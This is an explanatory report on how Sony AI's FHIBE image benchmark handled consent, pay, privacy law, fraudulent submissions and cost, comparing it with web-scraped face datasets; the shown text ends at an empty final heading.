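# How Sony AI's FHIBE dataset handled consent, payment and privacy

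## What FHIBE is and why Sony AI avoided web-scraped images

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, pronounced "Feebee") is a collection of photographs of people used to test computer vision models for bias. These models are AI systems that interpret images, for example by finding faces, tracing the outline of a body or judging whether two photographs show the same person. Bias here means making more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, or attaching stereotypes to them.

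Sony AI, a research company within the Sony Group, built and funded FHIBE. Alice Xiang, who heads AI governance for the whole group and leads Sony AI's ethics research, ran the project. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) described the dataset in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature* on 5 November 2025. Xiang said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the work took three years, or about five counting the research that led up to it. People signed a consent form and then submitted photographs of themselves for pay, whereas researchers building earlier datasets had mostly copied pictures from the web.

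The first release contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Of these people, 1,711 are primary subjects, who submitted the pictures, and 417 are secondary subjects, who appear beside a primary subject. Both counts include the 147 people who appear in both roles. The photographs date from May 2011 to January 2024, since participants could send in pictures they already had.

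About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, compared with 4% from Europe. In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Sony AI's technical description of the dataset, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) write that the team aimed for roughly equal shares of 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Crowdsourcing did not achieve this, and older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented.

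Each photograph is labelled so that testers can tell which groups a model fails. The subjects reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, among other things. Paid workers added what the team calls pixel-level annotations: a box around each face, the position of 33 points on the body, and outlines of up to 28 kinds of region, such as hair, left arm or jewellery. Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone yields 1,234 groups, but half of them have nine images or fewer. Comparisons between such specific groups therefore rest on little data, and Xiang and colleagues left out any group with fewer than ten people when they looked for those on which models performed best and worst.

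FHIBE is an evaluation dataset. Developers may use it to test finished models, but not to train models other than tools that detect or reduce bias.

### Who took part

Sony AI hired data vendors, companies that keep large pools of online workers, to recruit image subjects and deliver their photographs. Annotators, some of them vendor employees and some crowdworkers, then marked up the images. Quality assurance (QA) annotators at the vendors checked that work, and four "QA specialists", contractors whom Sony hired directly, checked it again. Sony's own documents give different figures for the size of this workforce. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists 333 annotators and 79 QA annotators, while Hutiri and Hoag give 296 annotators and 184 QA workers.

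Some images also included bystanders who had not consented, such as people walking past in the background. The team removed these people, whom Sony's documents call "non-consensual subjects," from the images before release.

### How researchers usually got their faces

Most face datasets began with web scraping, in which a program downloads pictures in bulk from photo-sharing sites, search results or news pages. Workers then label the pictures. Researchers still use these datasets routinely. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (August 2026), a study of face perception, trained models on four of them. CelebA has 202,599 pictures of celebrities from the internet. FairFace has 108,501 pictures, mostly from the photo site Flickr, and FFHQ has 70,000 from Flickr. UTKFace has more than 20,000 from across the internet.

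Universities normally require a review board to approve research on human beings, but the rules class data that is already public as carrying minimal risk. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* that researchers could therefore gather millions of "public" faces without asking anyone.

Scraped images are also poorly suited to testing for bias. The people in them haven't reported their own age, gender or race, so annotators have to guess from appearance. In MIAP, a set of labels for people in the large image collection Open Images, annotators could not assign an age group to 40.2% of the people. When annotators guess wrong, the error carries over into any comparison between groups.

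Public criticism led some owners to withdraw their datasets, but this had limited effect. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan traced what happened to MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, after the company took it down in April 2019. Microsoft told the press that "the research challenge is over" and did not tell anyone to stop using the data. Copies stayed available on Academic Torrents and Archive.org. Five derived datasets still offered the original images, and 20 GitHub repositories still offered models trained on them. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited the dataset or its derivatives, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses in papers published in 2020.

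The licence was also ineffective. It allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 GitHub repositories released models trained on the dataset under licences that permit commercial use.

DukeMTMC was also withdrawn, although its pictures did not come from the web. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers use data, reports that the footage came from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014 and that researchers used it without the consent of the people filmed. The university's researchers withdrew the dataset in 2019 (in April according to Peng and colleagues, in June according to the survey), and one of its creators apologised for breaking ethics-board guidelines. The sample of papers contained 73 uses of DukeMTMC from 2020.

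Models tested on FHIBE may still have been trained on scraped images. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test three well-known models that verify identity from faces. Two of them, ArcFace and CurricularFace, were trained on a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, and the third, FaceNet, was trained on VGGFace2, another withdrawn dataset. Testing such a model on FHIBE avoids using scraped images for the test, but it doesn't help the people whose faces were used to train the model.

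### Why an open licence is not consent

Some dataset builders try to avoid trouble by taking only pictures with a Creative Commons licence, a standard public permission to reuse a work. Andrews and colleagues call this the "Creative Commons loophole". They object that the licence comes from the copyright holder, usually the photographer, and covers the photograph as a creative work. The person in the photograph has separate rights under privacy law, which the photographer cannot give away.

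The main such law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It protects personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, including a recognisable photograph. It gives stronger protection to biometric data, which is data drawn from bodily features that can single a person out, such as facial measurements. When an organisation relies on consent to use personal data, the GDPR requires that consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". Research ethics similarly requires informed consent, which means that people have enough information to decide, are able to understand it, and decide without pressure.

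Andrews and colleagues go further and treat every image of a face as biometric data that requires consent. This reading is broader than Recital 51 of the GDPR, which counts a photograph as biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that allow unique identification. Andrews and colleagues also acknowledge that consent is not the only lawful basis for using personal data. Their case against the loophole does not depend on the broad reading, because an image of a face is personal data even when it is not biometric data, and a copyright licence does not address personal data. They add that an Illinois law on biometric information requires the subject's consent even for pictures that are already public.

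The misconception persisted after their paper was published. *IndicFairFace* (2026) is a fairness dataset of Indian faces from Wikimedia Commons and other open repositories. According to its ethics statement, open licensing ensures that the people shown "implicitly or explicitly agreed" to reuse. That may be true of someone who uploaded a self-portrait, but not of someone photographed by a stranger in a market.

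Offering removal afterwards does not fix the problem. The makers of FFHQ let people opt out, but, as Andrews and colleagues point out, someone who never knew about the dataset has no reason to ask to be removed.

### The developer's dilemma

All this leaves a developer who wants to check a model for bias in an awkward position. Xiang described it to AIhub as a "catch-22": anyone trying to make a model more ethical had to use unethically sourced data to do it. Xiang and colleagues set out five options:

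- use a public dataset with diverse people and detailed labels, and accept the legal or ethical risk;
- use one of the few public datasets built on consent, which are very limited, and add the missing pixel-level annotations oneself;
- use a private dataset, which outsiders cannot inspect;
- use a withdrawn dataset that still circulates in derivative form;
- do not check for bias at all.

Doing nothing is the cheapest of these options and the least likely to draw complaints, so ethical concerns about data can lead to untested models.

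The list leaves out computer-generated people, which several groups now offer as a way around the problem. *Melange* (2026) is a bias benchmark of 126,400 synthetic images for models that handle both pictures and text. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents its large set of artificial faces as a direct response to the scandals over scraping. Synthetic faces protect real people only partly. The SynthFaces generator learned from numerical descriptions of faces in real datasets, and the paper claims no formal guarantee of privacy. Xiang and colleagues object instead that synthetic test images miss the nuances of real settings.

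### Sony's comparison with 27 other datasets

To support the claim that alternatives collected with consent were lacking, Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets of people that researchers had used to study fairness. Most were scraped or built from other scraped datasets. Seven had been revoked by their makers, typically without a reason given. Only four came with any mention of consent from the people shown, and Xiang and colleagues criticized three of those by name.

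| Dataset | What it contains | What Xiang and colleagues found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries | Details of how the makers obtained consent; pixel-level annotations; full bodies and varied backgrounds |
| Chicago Face Database | Portraits for psychology research | Details of how the makers obtained consent; full bodies and varied backgrounds |
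| Dollar Street | Pictures from across countries and income levels | AI development as a stated purpose; any sign that people agreed to the use of their biometric or other personal data; pixel-level annotations |

The criticism of Dollar Street is more serious than that of Casual Conversations v2 and the Chicago Face Database, because people who agree to appear in one project have not thereby agreed to another. The complaint about the other two is that their makers did not describe the consent process, which does not show that anyone was misled. The limits on content are easier to verify. A developer cannot use pictures of heads and shoulders to test a model that tracks body posture. The Chicago set is also small. *True to Tone* (2026), a study of skin tone in virtual humans, reports 597 people in the main set, with later additions of 88 people of multiracial ancestry and 142 images of people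 recruited in Delhi.

Sony made this comparison itself, using criteria that favor the features it designed FHIBE to have. Casual Conversations v2 has 2.8 times as many people as FHIBE, and scraped datasets show more varied scenes than FHIBE does. Still, it is hard to attribute the count of four in 27 to Sony's choice of criteria, because it depends only on whether the makers mentioned consent.

Datasets published since then suggest that researchers still reuse existing pictures. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and Nijssen, 2026) took 16,256 images from an existing face-detection dataset and labelled each face by perceived ethnicity and sex. FHIBE avoids this guesswork by using self-reported labels. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, also uses existing public data, but like FHIBE it relies on self-reported labels, in this case the race or colour that politicians declared.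 A university ethics committee approved it, and its makers share it only with academics who request it. Politicians are unusual, however, because few other groups have publicly declared their race and also appear in hours of public video.

### The recommendations behind the protocol

FHIBE's method follows advice that Andrews and colleagues had published two years earlier for people building datasets to test for bias. They urged builders to write down a dataset's purpose before collecting anything, and not to repurpose old data. They said builders should obtain informed consent from every person identifiable in an image and give each of them an easy way to revoke it. Builders should also ask people to describe themselves instead of having annotators guess, and pay contributors more than the local minimum wage. Andrews and colleagues also advised removing bystanders completely, including their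 clothes, because a person whose face is blurred can still be recognisable.

Andrews and colleagues expected resistance to their recommendations. They warned that managing consent could overwhelm small organisations and that the approach might not work for training sets of billions of images. All six later worked on FHIBE, where they tested their own recommendations with a large company's money and lawyers. Even so, Xiang told AIhub that the team had initially thought putting the advice into practice "wouldn't be that big of a deal" but found it far harder.

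## How participants were recruited and gave consent

Sony AI's data vendors collected the participants' photographs and signatures, so valid consent depended on how well the vendors followed Sony AI's instructions.

### Choosing the vendors

Hutiri and Hoag write that Sony AI vetted vendors in three rounds. It first compared ten vendors on the diversity of their worker pools, annotation services, timelines and prices. It also searched online for complaints or legal action by people who had worked for them. Six vendors then took part in a small trial that tested the quality of their deliveries and their privacy standards. Sony AI chose four of the six after examining their security and ability to comply with privacy rules. But Xiang and colleagues write that the images came from three vendors, and neither account explains what happened to the fourth.

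Before collection began, Sony AI checked that each vendor could obtain proper consent and turn away people from excluded places. Vendors had to submit the text and pictures of their recruitment adverts for approval. Each vendor also had to report where it would advertise and how it would calculate pay, according to a companion document about the workforce, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Vendors could subcontract the work only with Sony's permission. Xiang said in Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) that the team's requirements turned out to be "far above the industry standard".

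### From invitation to upload

A participant's first contact with the project was an invitation from a vendor. Sony AI specified what it had to include:

- the goal, which was to help AI systems work more fairly for diverse people;
- the fact that participants' images, demographic details and labels would become public, for use in developing and evaluating AI;
- a promise that names and email addresses would stay private, and that users of the data would have to agree not to re-identify anyone;
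- the pay range, the technical requirements for photographs and the personal details that participants would have to report;
- the risks of publication, including deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI), catfishing (using someone's pictures to pose as another person online) and unwanted commercial or political use;
- the minimum age, the need to sign a consent form and a contact for questions.

The team also reviewed the vendors' project pages to make sure that people saw the main points before they had invested any time.

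Participants then took an English test, because all the project's materials were in English. The vendor picked three multiple-choice questions at random from a question bank, and participants had to answer two correctly. They had two attempts. One sample question asked for a word similar in meaning to "significant" and offered "unimportant", "important" and "trivial". The test was easy to pass, since if every question had three options, someone guessing at random had a 26% chance of passing on each attempt and a 45% chance within two. Vendors did not share the results with Sony.

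Participants who passed could sign the consent form electronically, and they received a copy. By signing, they agreed to three things:

- Sony AI could share images of their face and body, their biometric data and other information about them and their surroundings.
- Sony AI and others could use this data for FHIBE's stated purposes, chiefly testing AI models for bias and reducing it.
- Sony AI could transfer the data to the United States and to other countries where the law might protect it less well than at home.

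Hutiri and Hoag summarise the form, although the datasheet template calls for its exact wording, so readers of the datasheet can't judge how clearly the form explained the risks. Sony AI's *Privacy Policy* on the FHIBE website doesn't help either, because it covers people who download the dataset, not the people in it.

Each image also needed a copyright agreement signed by whoever held the rights to it. Requiring both this agreement and the consent form avoids the "Creative Commons loophole". Sony AI later rejected 5,855 images because of problems with the consent or copyright form.

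Participants could then upload up to ten photographs each, and they described themselves and the scene. Xiang and colleagues also value this self-reporting because it means participants know what information the project holds about them.

### Secondary subjects and annotators

Secondary subjects also had to sign the consent form, so a primary subject could not consent for a friend or partner. But the primary subject submitted the pictures, and Sony AI chose not to ask participants for documents such as driving licences. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) presents this choice as a way to protect privacy. Not having these documents also made it harder to confirm that the second signature came from the person in the picture.

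Annotators signed a different consent form, which covered information about themselves. Sony AI wanted to publish their age group, pronouns and ancestry alongside their work, since an annotator's background might affect how they label an image. Xiang and colleagues write that annotators could choose whether to disclose these details. Hutiri and Hoag write that only vendors' employees had this choice, and that crowdworkers had to provide demographic information to join the project, although they could answer "prefer not to say" on pronouns. Consent is less free when paid work depends on it. Many of those who had a choice refused. Xiang and colleagues report that 50 of the 333 annotators and 50 of the 79 QA annotators gave no demographic details.

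### Safeguards against pressure

Only adults could take part. Xiang told AIhub that including children would have made the dataset more useful and diverse but raised complicated questions about privacy and rights. Sony AI also excluded vulnerable adults, meaning people whose disability, illness or cognitive impairment could seriously limit their ability to protect themselves from neglect, abuse or violence.

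The vendors also could not reward participants for recruiting other people, since a friend or relative who earns a bonus has a reason to pressure them into joining. They could not help people sign up or submit pictures, apart from providing tutorials and general technical support, because Xiang and colleagues worried that helpers might rush participants through the consent form.

The ban on help meant that someone who struggled with the English form could not ask the vendor to go through it with them, though the form did give a Sony email address for questions. Money can also pressure people to take part. The median image subject earned 12 times the local minimum wage, and 71.5% of the images come from lower-middle-income countries, where such an offer may be hard to refuse.

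### Ethics review

An outside review board at WCG Clinical, a commercial company that reviews research on people, approved the project (study number 1352290) before data collection began in April 2023. Sony's research division also ran its own ethics review. In-house lawyers, outside lawyers and Sony's AI Ethics Office carried out a privacy impact assessment, a structured study of what could go wrong for the people whose data a project uses.

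Hutiri and Hoag write that the collection posed "no more than minimal risk", because taking a photograph is unlikely to cause physical or financial harm beyond the risks of daily life. That is true of taking the photograph, but the main danger comes from publishing it. The impact assessment did cover publication, listing deepfakes, catfishing and the sale of data as risks, and noting that a person's pronouns could expose them to discrimination in some countries.

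### Why pronouns and ancestry

A dataset for testing bias needs demographic labels, but publishing them can harm the people they describe. Xiang and colleagues tried to limit this risk by asking for pronouns instead of gender identity or sex assigned at birth. People often state their pronouns publicly, whereas the other two labels can reveal that someone is transgender or intersex. Participants could choose more than one set of pronouns or decline to answer.

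Xiang and colleagues defend collecting pronouns by arguing that gender and sex don't reliably match what a camera sees either. Their account conflicts with one passage in the datasheet, which lists gender identity and biological sex among the details that participants reported. That passage is probably wrong, because neither appears in the datasheet's table of labels or in the full list that accompanies the *Nature* paper.

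The team chose ancestry over race because racial categories vary from country to country, and participants around the world would not have understood them in the same way. Some countries also restrict the collection of racial data, and Xiang and colleagues give France as an example. For ancestry, which refers to places, participants had to choose at least one of five world regions and could add subregions, such as Western Africa or South-eastern Asia.

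Ancestry has weaknesses too. Some people don't know their family history, and others have roots in many places. Ancestry may also be a poor guide to appearance, which is what a vision model responds to, so FHIBE has separate labels for skin tone, hair and eye colour.

### How the design fits the GDPR

Xiang and colleagues designed the consent form to comply with the GDPR and similar laws. They believe FHIBE is the first public dataset of its kind to include images collected with consent in the EU.

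Article 9 prohibits the use of especially sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It covers health data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. Asking about ancestry instead of race probably does not avoid this rule, since ancestry can reveal ethnic origin. FHIBE also asked participants optional questions about pregnancy and disability. A signed form is a standard way to make consent explicit.

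Article 13 requires an organisation that collects people's data to tell them, among other things, who is collecting it, why, who will receive it, how long it will be kept and what rights they have. The invitation and consent form covered much of this. Hutiri and Hoag state that Sony will not keep any individual's data for more than 20 years, but they don't say whether participants learned of that limit.

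Article 49 covers transfers to countries outside the EU. If no other legal safeguard is in place, an organisation may rely on explicit consent, provided it has warned people of the risks. The clause on the United States follows this model. Sony AI stores the data on a server there, but approved users in most of the world can download a copy.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment when a project is likely to create high risks for people, and Sony carried one out.

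The consent form had to satisfy both privacy law and research ethics. Tiffany Georgievski, a lawyer on the project, told Sony AI that the two fields understand consent differently and that a team that doesn't reconcile them early will "run into trouble".

The legal contrast between FHIBE and scraping may soon weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and other digital laws to cut companies' costs, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this version would expressly allow developers to use personal data to build and run AI systems without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interest". This existing legal ground applies when an organisation genuinely needs the data and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that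 need. AI developers often rely on it already, but whether they may do so is disputed. The Austrian privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the change would create "massive loopholes for AI".

None of this is law yet. KIberblick reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and it must then negotiate with the member states. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' text keeps the current definition of personal data, so a recognisable photograph would still count as personal data. Legitimate interest alone does not satisfy Article 9, so a scraper who labels people by ethnicity would need a further exception.

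If the change passes, scraping faces for AI will have a stronger legal basis in the EU. FHIBE would still differ because its participants knew about the dataset and agreed to be in it. When an organisation relies on legitimate interest, people can object only if they find out that it is using their data. Andrews and colleagues saw the same weakness in FFHQ's opt-out.

### Who could not take part

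Sony AI excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington and mainland China, as well as residents of countries under US sanctions. According to the crowdwork sheet, it also excluded nationals of sanctioned countries. These are large gaps in a dataset meant to represent the world, because the four states hold more than a quarter of the US population and mainland China has about a sixth of the world's.

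Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for these exclusions, so any explanation is inference. The sanctions rule is the easiest to explain, because US law restricts payments to people in sanctioned countries. A likely reason for excluding China is its 2021 privacy law, which restricts the transfer of personal data abroad.

The four states all have strict laws on biometric or personal data. When collection began, Illinois, Texas and Washington were the only states with laws specifically about companies' use of biometric data, and California had the country's best-known general privacy law. The Illinois law poses the greatest legal risk to companies because it requires a written release before they collect someone's biometric data and lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000 without proving harm. In Texas, only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

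FHIBE's signed forms might have met the Illinois requirement for Sony, but they might not have protected everyone who downloads the dataset. The Illinois law exempts photographs, but courts have allowed lawsuits over facial measurements that software takes from them, and a developer who tests face verification on FHIBE takes such measurements. The law's reach is also uncertain. Yew and Xiang pointed out in *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022) that most lawsuits under it had settled before courts could clarify how it applies to this technology. Xiang therefore knew of this problem before FHIBE's collection began.

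Sony AI recruited in the EU, so strict rules alone cannot explain why it excluded some US states. The risk of private lawsuits with fixed damages may explain the exclusion of Illinois, but it explains the exclusion of Texas and California less well. Xiang and colleagues criticise earlier consent-based datasets for lacking people from places with stringent regulation, but FHIBE also leaves out the US states where people had some of the strongest rights over their biometric data.

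### How informed the consent was

English-only materials are a weak point in a project that recruited worldwide. The GDPR requires organisations to explain how they use personal data in clear and plain language, but a form that is plain to a native speaker can be difficult for someone reading it in a third language. The test did little to show whether participants understood the form, because a person may know that "significant" means "important" without understanding what it means to release biometric data to strangers.

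The team believes participants understood. Victoria Matthews, an AI policy specialist on the project, told Sony AI that some may never have considered what contributing to a dataset meant, but that they read the risks, asked questions and chose to take part. This is the organisers' own impression. Asking participants to explain in their own words what would happen to their pictures would have given better evidence.

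Unforeseen uses are a harder problem, because nobody can predict everything that others will do with a public photograph of a face. Some of the pictures date from 2011, long before convincing deepfakes existed. Jinru Xue, a data engineer on the team, would "love to see people use FHIBE in ways we didn't even expect", as long as they are responsible. Such open-ended use is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific. However, Recital 33 of the regulation lets people consent to an area of research, because researchers cannot always identify every purpose in advance. FHIBE's limits on use also narrow what participants were agreeing to, at least among users who obey them.

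Sony says the likelihood of harm is comparable to the risk people take when they post pictures and personal information on public websites or social media. FHIBE is safer in that it doesn't attach names to the pictures and requires users to register, but it also groups several pictures of the same person under one identifier and adds their age, ancestry, nationality and pronouns, which is riskier because few people would post all of that together. The comparison also sets a low standard, because one ordinary risk of posting a photograph online is that someone will scrape it for an AI dataset. FHIBE's makers created it because they consider such scraping unacceptable.

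## Payment, false submissions and the cost of the method

FHIBE's vendors paid image subjects, whereas people whose faces end up in scraped datasets receive nothing. Payment was fairer, but it also gave people a reason to submit photographs of someone else. Sony AI had to search for such photographs, and it removed thousands that looked suspicious.

### The pay rule

Pay for each task had to be at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time the task would take. This rule covered image subjects and the crowdworkers who marked up or checked images. Sony AI asked each vendor to report the least it would pay for each task in each region, then compared these rates with the minimum wages in the International Labour Organization's *Global Wage Report 2020-21*. Where that was not possible, it used the minimum wage of a country with a similar GDP per person.

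Suppose a country's minimum wage is $1.50 an hour, and signing the forms, uploading photographs and describing them is estimated to take 40 minutes. The vendor must then pay at least $1. A participant who is paid $1 but needs 80 minutes, perhaps because English is their third language, earns only 75 cents an hour, even though the vendor has followed the rule. The time estimate therefore matters as much as the wage, but Xiang and colleagues don't publish the estimates.

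Most image subjects earned far more than the minimum. Median pay was 12 times the minimum wage, which would be $12 for the 40 minutes in the invented example. But half earned less than that, and 12 times a very low wage can still be modest. If the minimum wage were 50 cents an hour, 12 times that would be $6, less than the US federal minimum of $7.25.

Xiang and colleagues do not disclose how much participants received or the median pay for annotators. Sony AI spent an average of $10.75 on each image it collected, so an image subject who submitted six images would have received about $65 if the vendors had passed on all of the money. The real figure was presumably lower, since vendors have their own costs.

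Less is known about the annotators, who did the slow work of outlining bodies and faces. Their numbers add up to 412 in the supplement but 480 in the datasheet. It is also unclear how many of them the wage rule covered. Xiang and colleagues apply it to crowdworkers, including some who checked annotations, but their supplement defines every QA annotator as a vendor employee.

### Whether high pay weakens consent

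Research ethicists have long worried that generous payment can undermine consent. The Belmont Report (1979), a founding document of American research ethics, defined undue influence as an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward" offered to get someone to agree. It added that an ordinarily acceptable offer may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. Someone who badly needs the money might skim FHIBE's warning about deepfakes.

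In *Ending Concerns About Undue Inducement* (2004), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued that payment is a problem only if it leads people to take an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and that a review board should already have rejected any study with such a risk. A review board approved FHIBE, but Hutiri and Hoag call the risk minimal without counting the risk from publication, so Emanuel's argument is less reassuring here.

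In *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (2021), Halpern and colleagues offered US patients different sums, up to $500, to join two real clinical trials. They found no evidence that larger offers put special pressure on the poor or made people overlook risks. This counts against the strongest form of the worry, but joining a trial at an American hospital is quite different from releasing images of one's face to strangers worldwide.

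On balance, cutting pay to avoid tempting people would have been a poor way to protect consent. Low pay raises the problem of exploitation. If Sony AI had paid less, participants would have taken the same risks for less money, and the company would have kept the difference. The poorest would probably have taken part anyway. A minimum wage also pays only for time, and these participants gave up some control over their likeness, so there is a good case for paying well above it. Participants could also withdraw later without losing their pay, so nobody had to stay in the dataset for the money.

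### Why the method attracted false submissions

Xiang and colleagues suspect that their own ethical choices encouraged fraud. Because the minimum payment rose with the local minimum wage, people could earn more by claiming to live in a richer country and submitting pictures from the web taken there. Vendors also offered more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, so a 25-year-old could earn more by submitting photographs of a 70-year-old.

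The design also made fraud hard to detect. Sony AI wanted natural scenes and a wide range of people, so it recruited online and accepted old photographs. Passing off someone else's picture would be much harder if participants were photographed in a studio or had to photograph themselves in a set pose. Participants didn't have to show identity documents, though they had to agree not to submit to more than one vendor, and vendors could ban people who cheated from their platforms.

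A false submission defeats the purpose of the method because the person pictured has not consented and a stranger has supplied the "self-reported" age and ancestry. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that the team accepted details such as age and pronouns as reported because it had no way to validate them.

### How Sony AI looked for copied photographs

Sony AI first ran the images through Web Detect, a Google service that looks for copies of a picture online. If the service found any of a person's photographs, Sony AI dropped all of that person's images. This removed 321 images of 70 people.

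Xiang and colleagues report that the service had a false-positive rate of 62%, apparently meaning that about six in ten matches were only similar pictures, for example of the same landmark. It also missed copies. It returned few results for pictures of people, sometimes matched the clothes instead of the person, and may not have covered social media pages that require a login.

Human reviewers therefore checked the images as well. They noted suspicious patterns, such as a landmark that contradicted the participant's stated location, and the research team later decided what to exclude. One QA specialist also developed a way to find more copies, using Google Lens, an image search tool, to work out where a photograph was taken and then spending a limited time searching for the same picture online. This worked only for distinctive places and took too long to apply to every image, but it helped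 the team judge which patterns were the most suspicious.

A mismatch between how people looked and how they described themselves would have given reviewers only weak evidence of fraud, at least for skin tone. When Sony AI's specialists labelled a sample of images for apparent skin tone, the agreement between their labels and the vendors' labels scored only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect.

Together, the automated and manual checks removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people. Web Detect accounted for about 8% of those images, so most removals depended on human judgement.

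### How many false submissions may remain

These removals left 2,017 people. The team picked 400 of them at random, repeated the manual search and found photographs of 14 online. It excluded those 14 and estimated that 3.5% of people in the dataset were suspicious, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points.

The team did not repeat this search for the other 1,617 people. If the same rate applies to them, about 57 (roughly 29 to 84, given the margin of error) would have photographs that a similar search could find. Most of them are probably still in FHIBE, since the release contains 1,981 people.

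The true number of false submissions in FHIBE could be lower or higher than the estimate of 57. Some of the 14 may have been honest, since many people post their own pictures online, but Xiang and colleagues removed them as a precaution. The search also could not detect someone who submitted a friend's private photographs.

The removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. This fits the pay explanation, since these people were either harder to recruit or more likely to come from places with higher wages. Search engines may also cover pictures from richer countries better, which would make copies from those countries easier to find. In that case, more of the undetected copies would show people from poorer countries.

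Whatever the cause, the removals further reduced groups that were already underrepresented in FHIBE. To test models that locate body joints, Xiang and colleagues had 6,057 images of people aged 18 to 29 but only 484 of people aged 60 or over. They had 5,249 images of people with African ancestry and 96 of people with ancestry in Oceania.

### From 28,703 images to 10,318

Sony AI released only 36% of the images it collected. Xiang and colleagues give figures for these steps:

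| Step | Images |
|---|---|
| Collected from three vendors | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or not meeting the specifications | 6,868 |
| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Left after these two steps | 15,980 |
| Removed for annotation errors, offensive content or other minor reasons | about 40 |
| Removed as suspicious | 3,848 |
| Released | 10,318 |

The strict specifications help explain the first round of removals. Participants had to use a device released in 2011 or later with a camera of at least 8 megapixels, and could not use filters, digital zoom or a blurred background. Photographs of the same person taken less than a week apart had to show different clothes, places and times of day.

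One in five of the collected images had problems with their consent or copyright forms, even though Sony AI had vetted the vendors. A dataset builder who trusted the vendors' paperwork might have published thousands of images without valid permission.

The steps in the table leave about 1,800 more images than Sony AI released. Hutiri and Hoag say the team also randomly dropped images from groups that had more than it needed, but they don't say how many. Sony AI also excluded images with prominent logos, but didn't give a number.

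### What it cost

The images cost nearly $308,500. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000. Dividing these sums by the number of images gives very different results depending on which images one counts:

| | Per collected image | Per released image |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | $10.75 | $29.90 |
| Images and fixed costs | $26.43 | $73.51 |

Xiang and colleagues quote $10.75, but $29.90 is more useful to someone planning a similar dataset, because they would also have to pay for images they later reject.

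Neither figure includes Sony AI's own staff. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and project managers worked on FHIBE at least part-time at various points over two to three years. Using invented numbers again, if they spent an average of a quarter of their time on it for two and a half years, and each cost $150,000 a year, that would add $2.3 million, three times all the other costs combined. Xiang told AIhub that the project was far more complicated than anything the vendors had handled before, and that the team spent a lot of time building its own quality-check system.

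Of the 27 datasets that Xiang and colleagues reviewed, only the Chicago Face Database came with information on cost, and its makers paid each participant $20. They also mention GeoDE, a set of 61,940 images for testing object recognition, which cost $1.08 per image, excluding researchers' time. FHIBE cost about 28 times as much per released image. But GeoDE does not focus on people, so its makers avoided much of the work on consent and privacy that made FHIBE expensive.

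### Less variety than scraped images

For all this money, FHIBE is less visually varied than the scraped datasets. Xiang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different images a dataset contains. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of every pair of lists goes into a table. The score is then

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table after dividing it by the number of images. They add up to 1 and show how evenly the images spread over different kinds of content. Two identical images score 1 and two with nothing in common score 2. If their similarity is 0.5, they score about 1.75.

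Xiang and colleagues calculated the score for whole images, for the scene with the people masked out, and for the people with the scene masked out. The Casual Conversations datasets lack the annotations needed for the two masked versions.

| Dataset | Collected with consent | Whole image | Scene only | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAP | No | 151.22 | 74.35 | 53.87 |
| FACET | No | 93.53 | 62.67 | 27.48 |
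| COCO | No | 86.17 | 53.60 | 33.47 |
| FHIBE | Yes | 69.61 | 31.18 | 28.70 |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Yes | 41.92 | – | – |
| Casual Conversations v1 | Yes | 28.65 | – | – |

FHIBE does much better than the other consent-based datasets. Its main weakness is that its scenes are about half as varied as those in FACET, a fairness benchmark, though its people are slightly more varied.

Consent may not be the main reason for this. Sony AI's specifications allowed at most two image subjects per picture and required the head to be visible in every one. At least 70% of each vendor's images had to show the primary subject's whole body. These rules favour pictures of one person standing in the middle of the frame, and a future project could relax them while still asking for consent.

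FHIBE's lack of variety makes it an easier test. Mask2Former, a model that traces people's outlines, scored 0.93 for people who use "she" and 0.95 for people who use "he" on FHIBE. On COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, it scored 0.79 for women and 0.81 for men. A developer who tests only on FHIBE could miss failures that appear in crowded or unusual scenes.

### Whether others could repeat it

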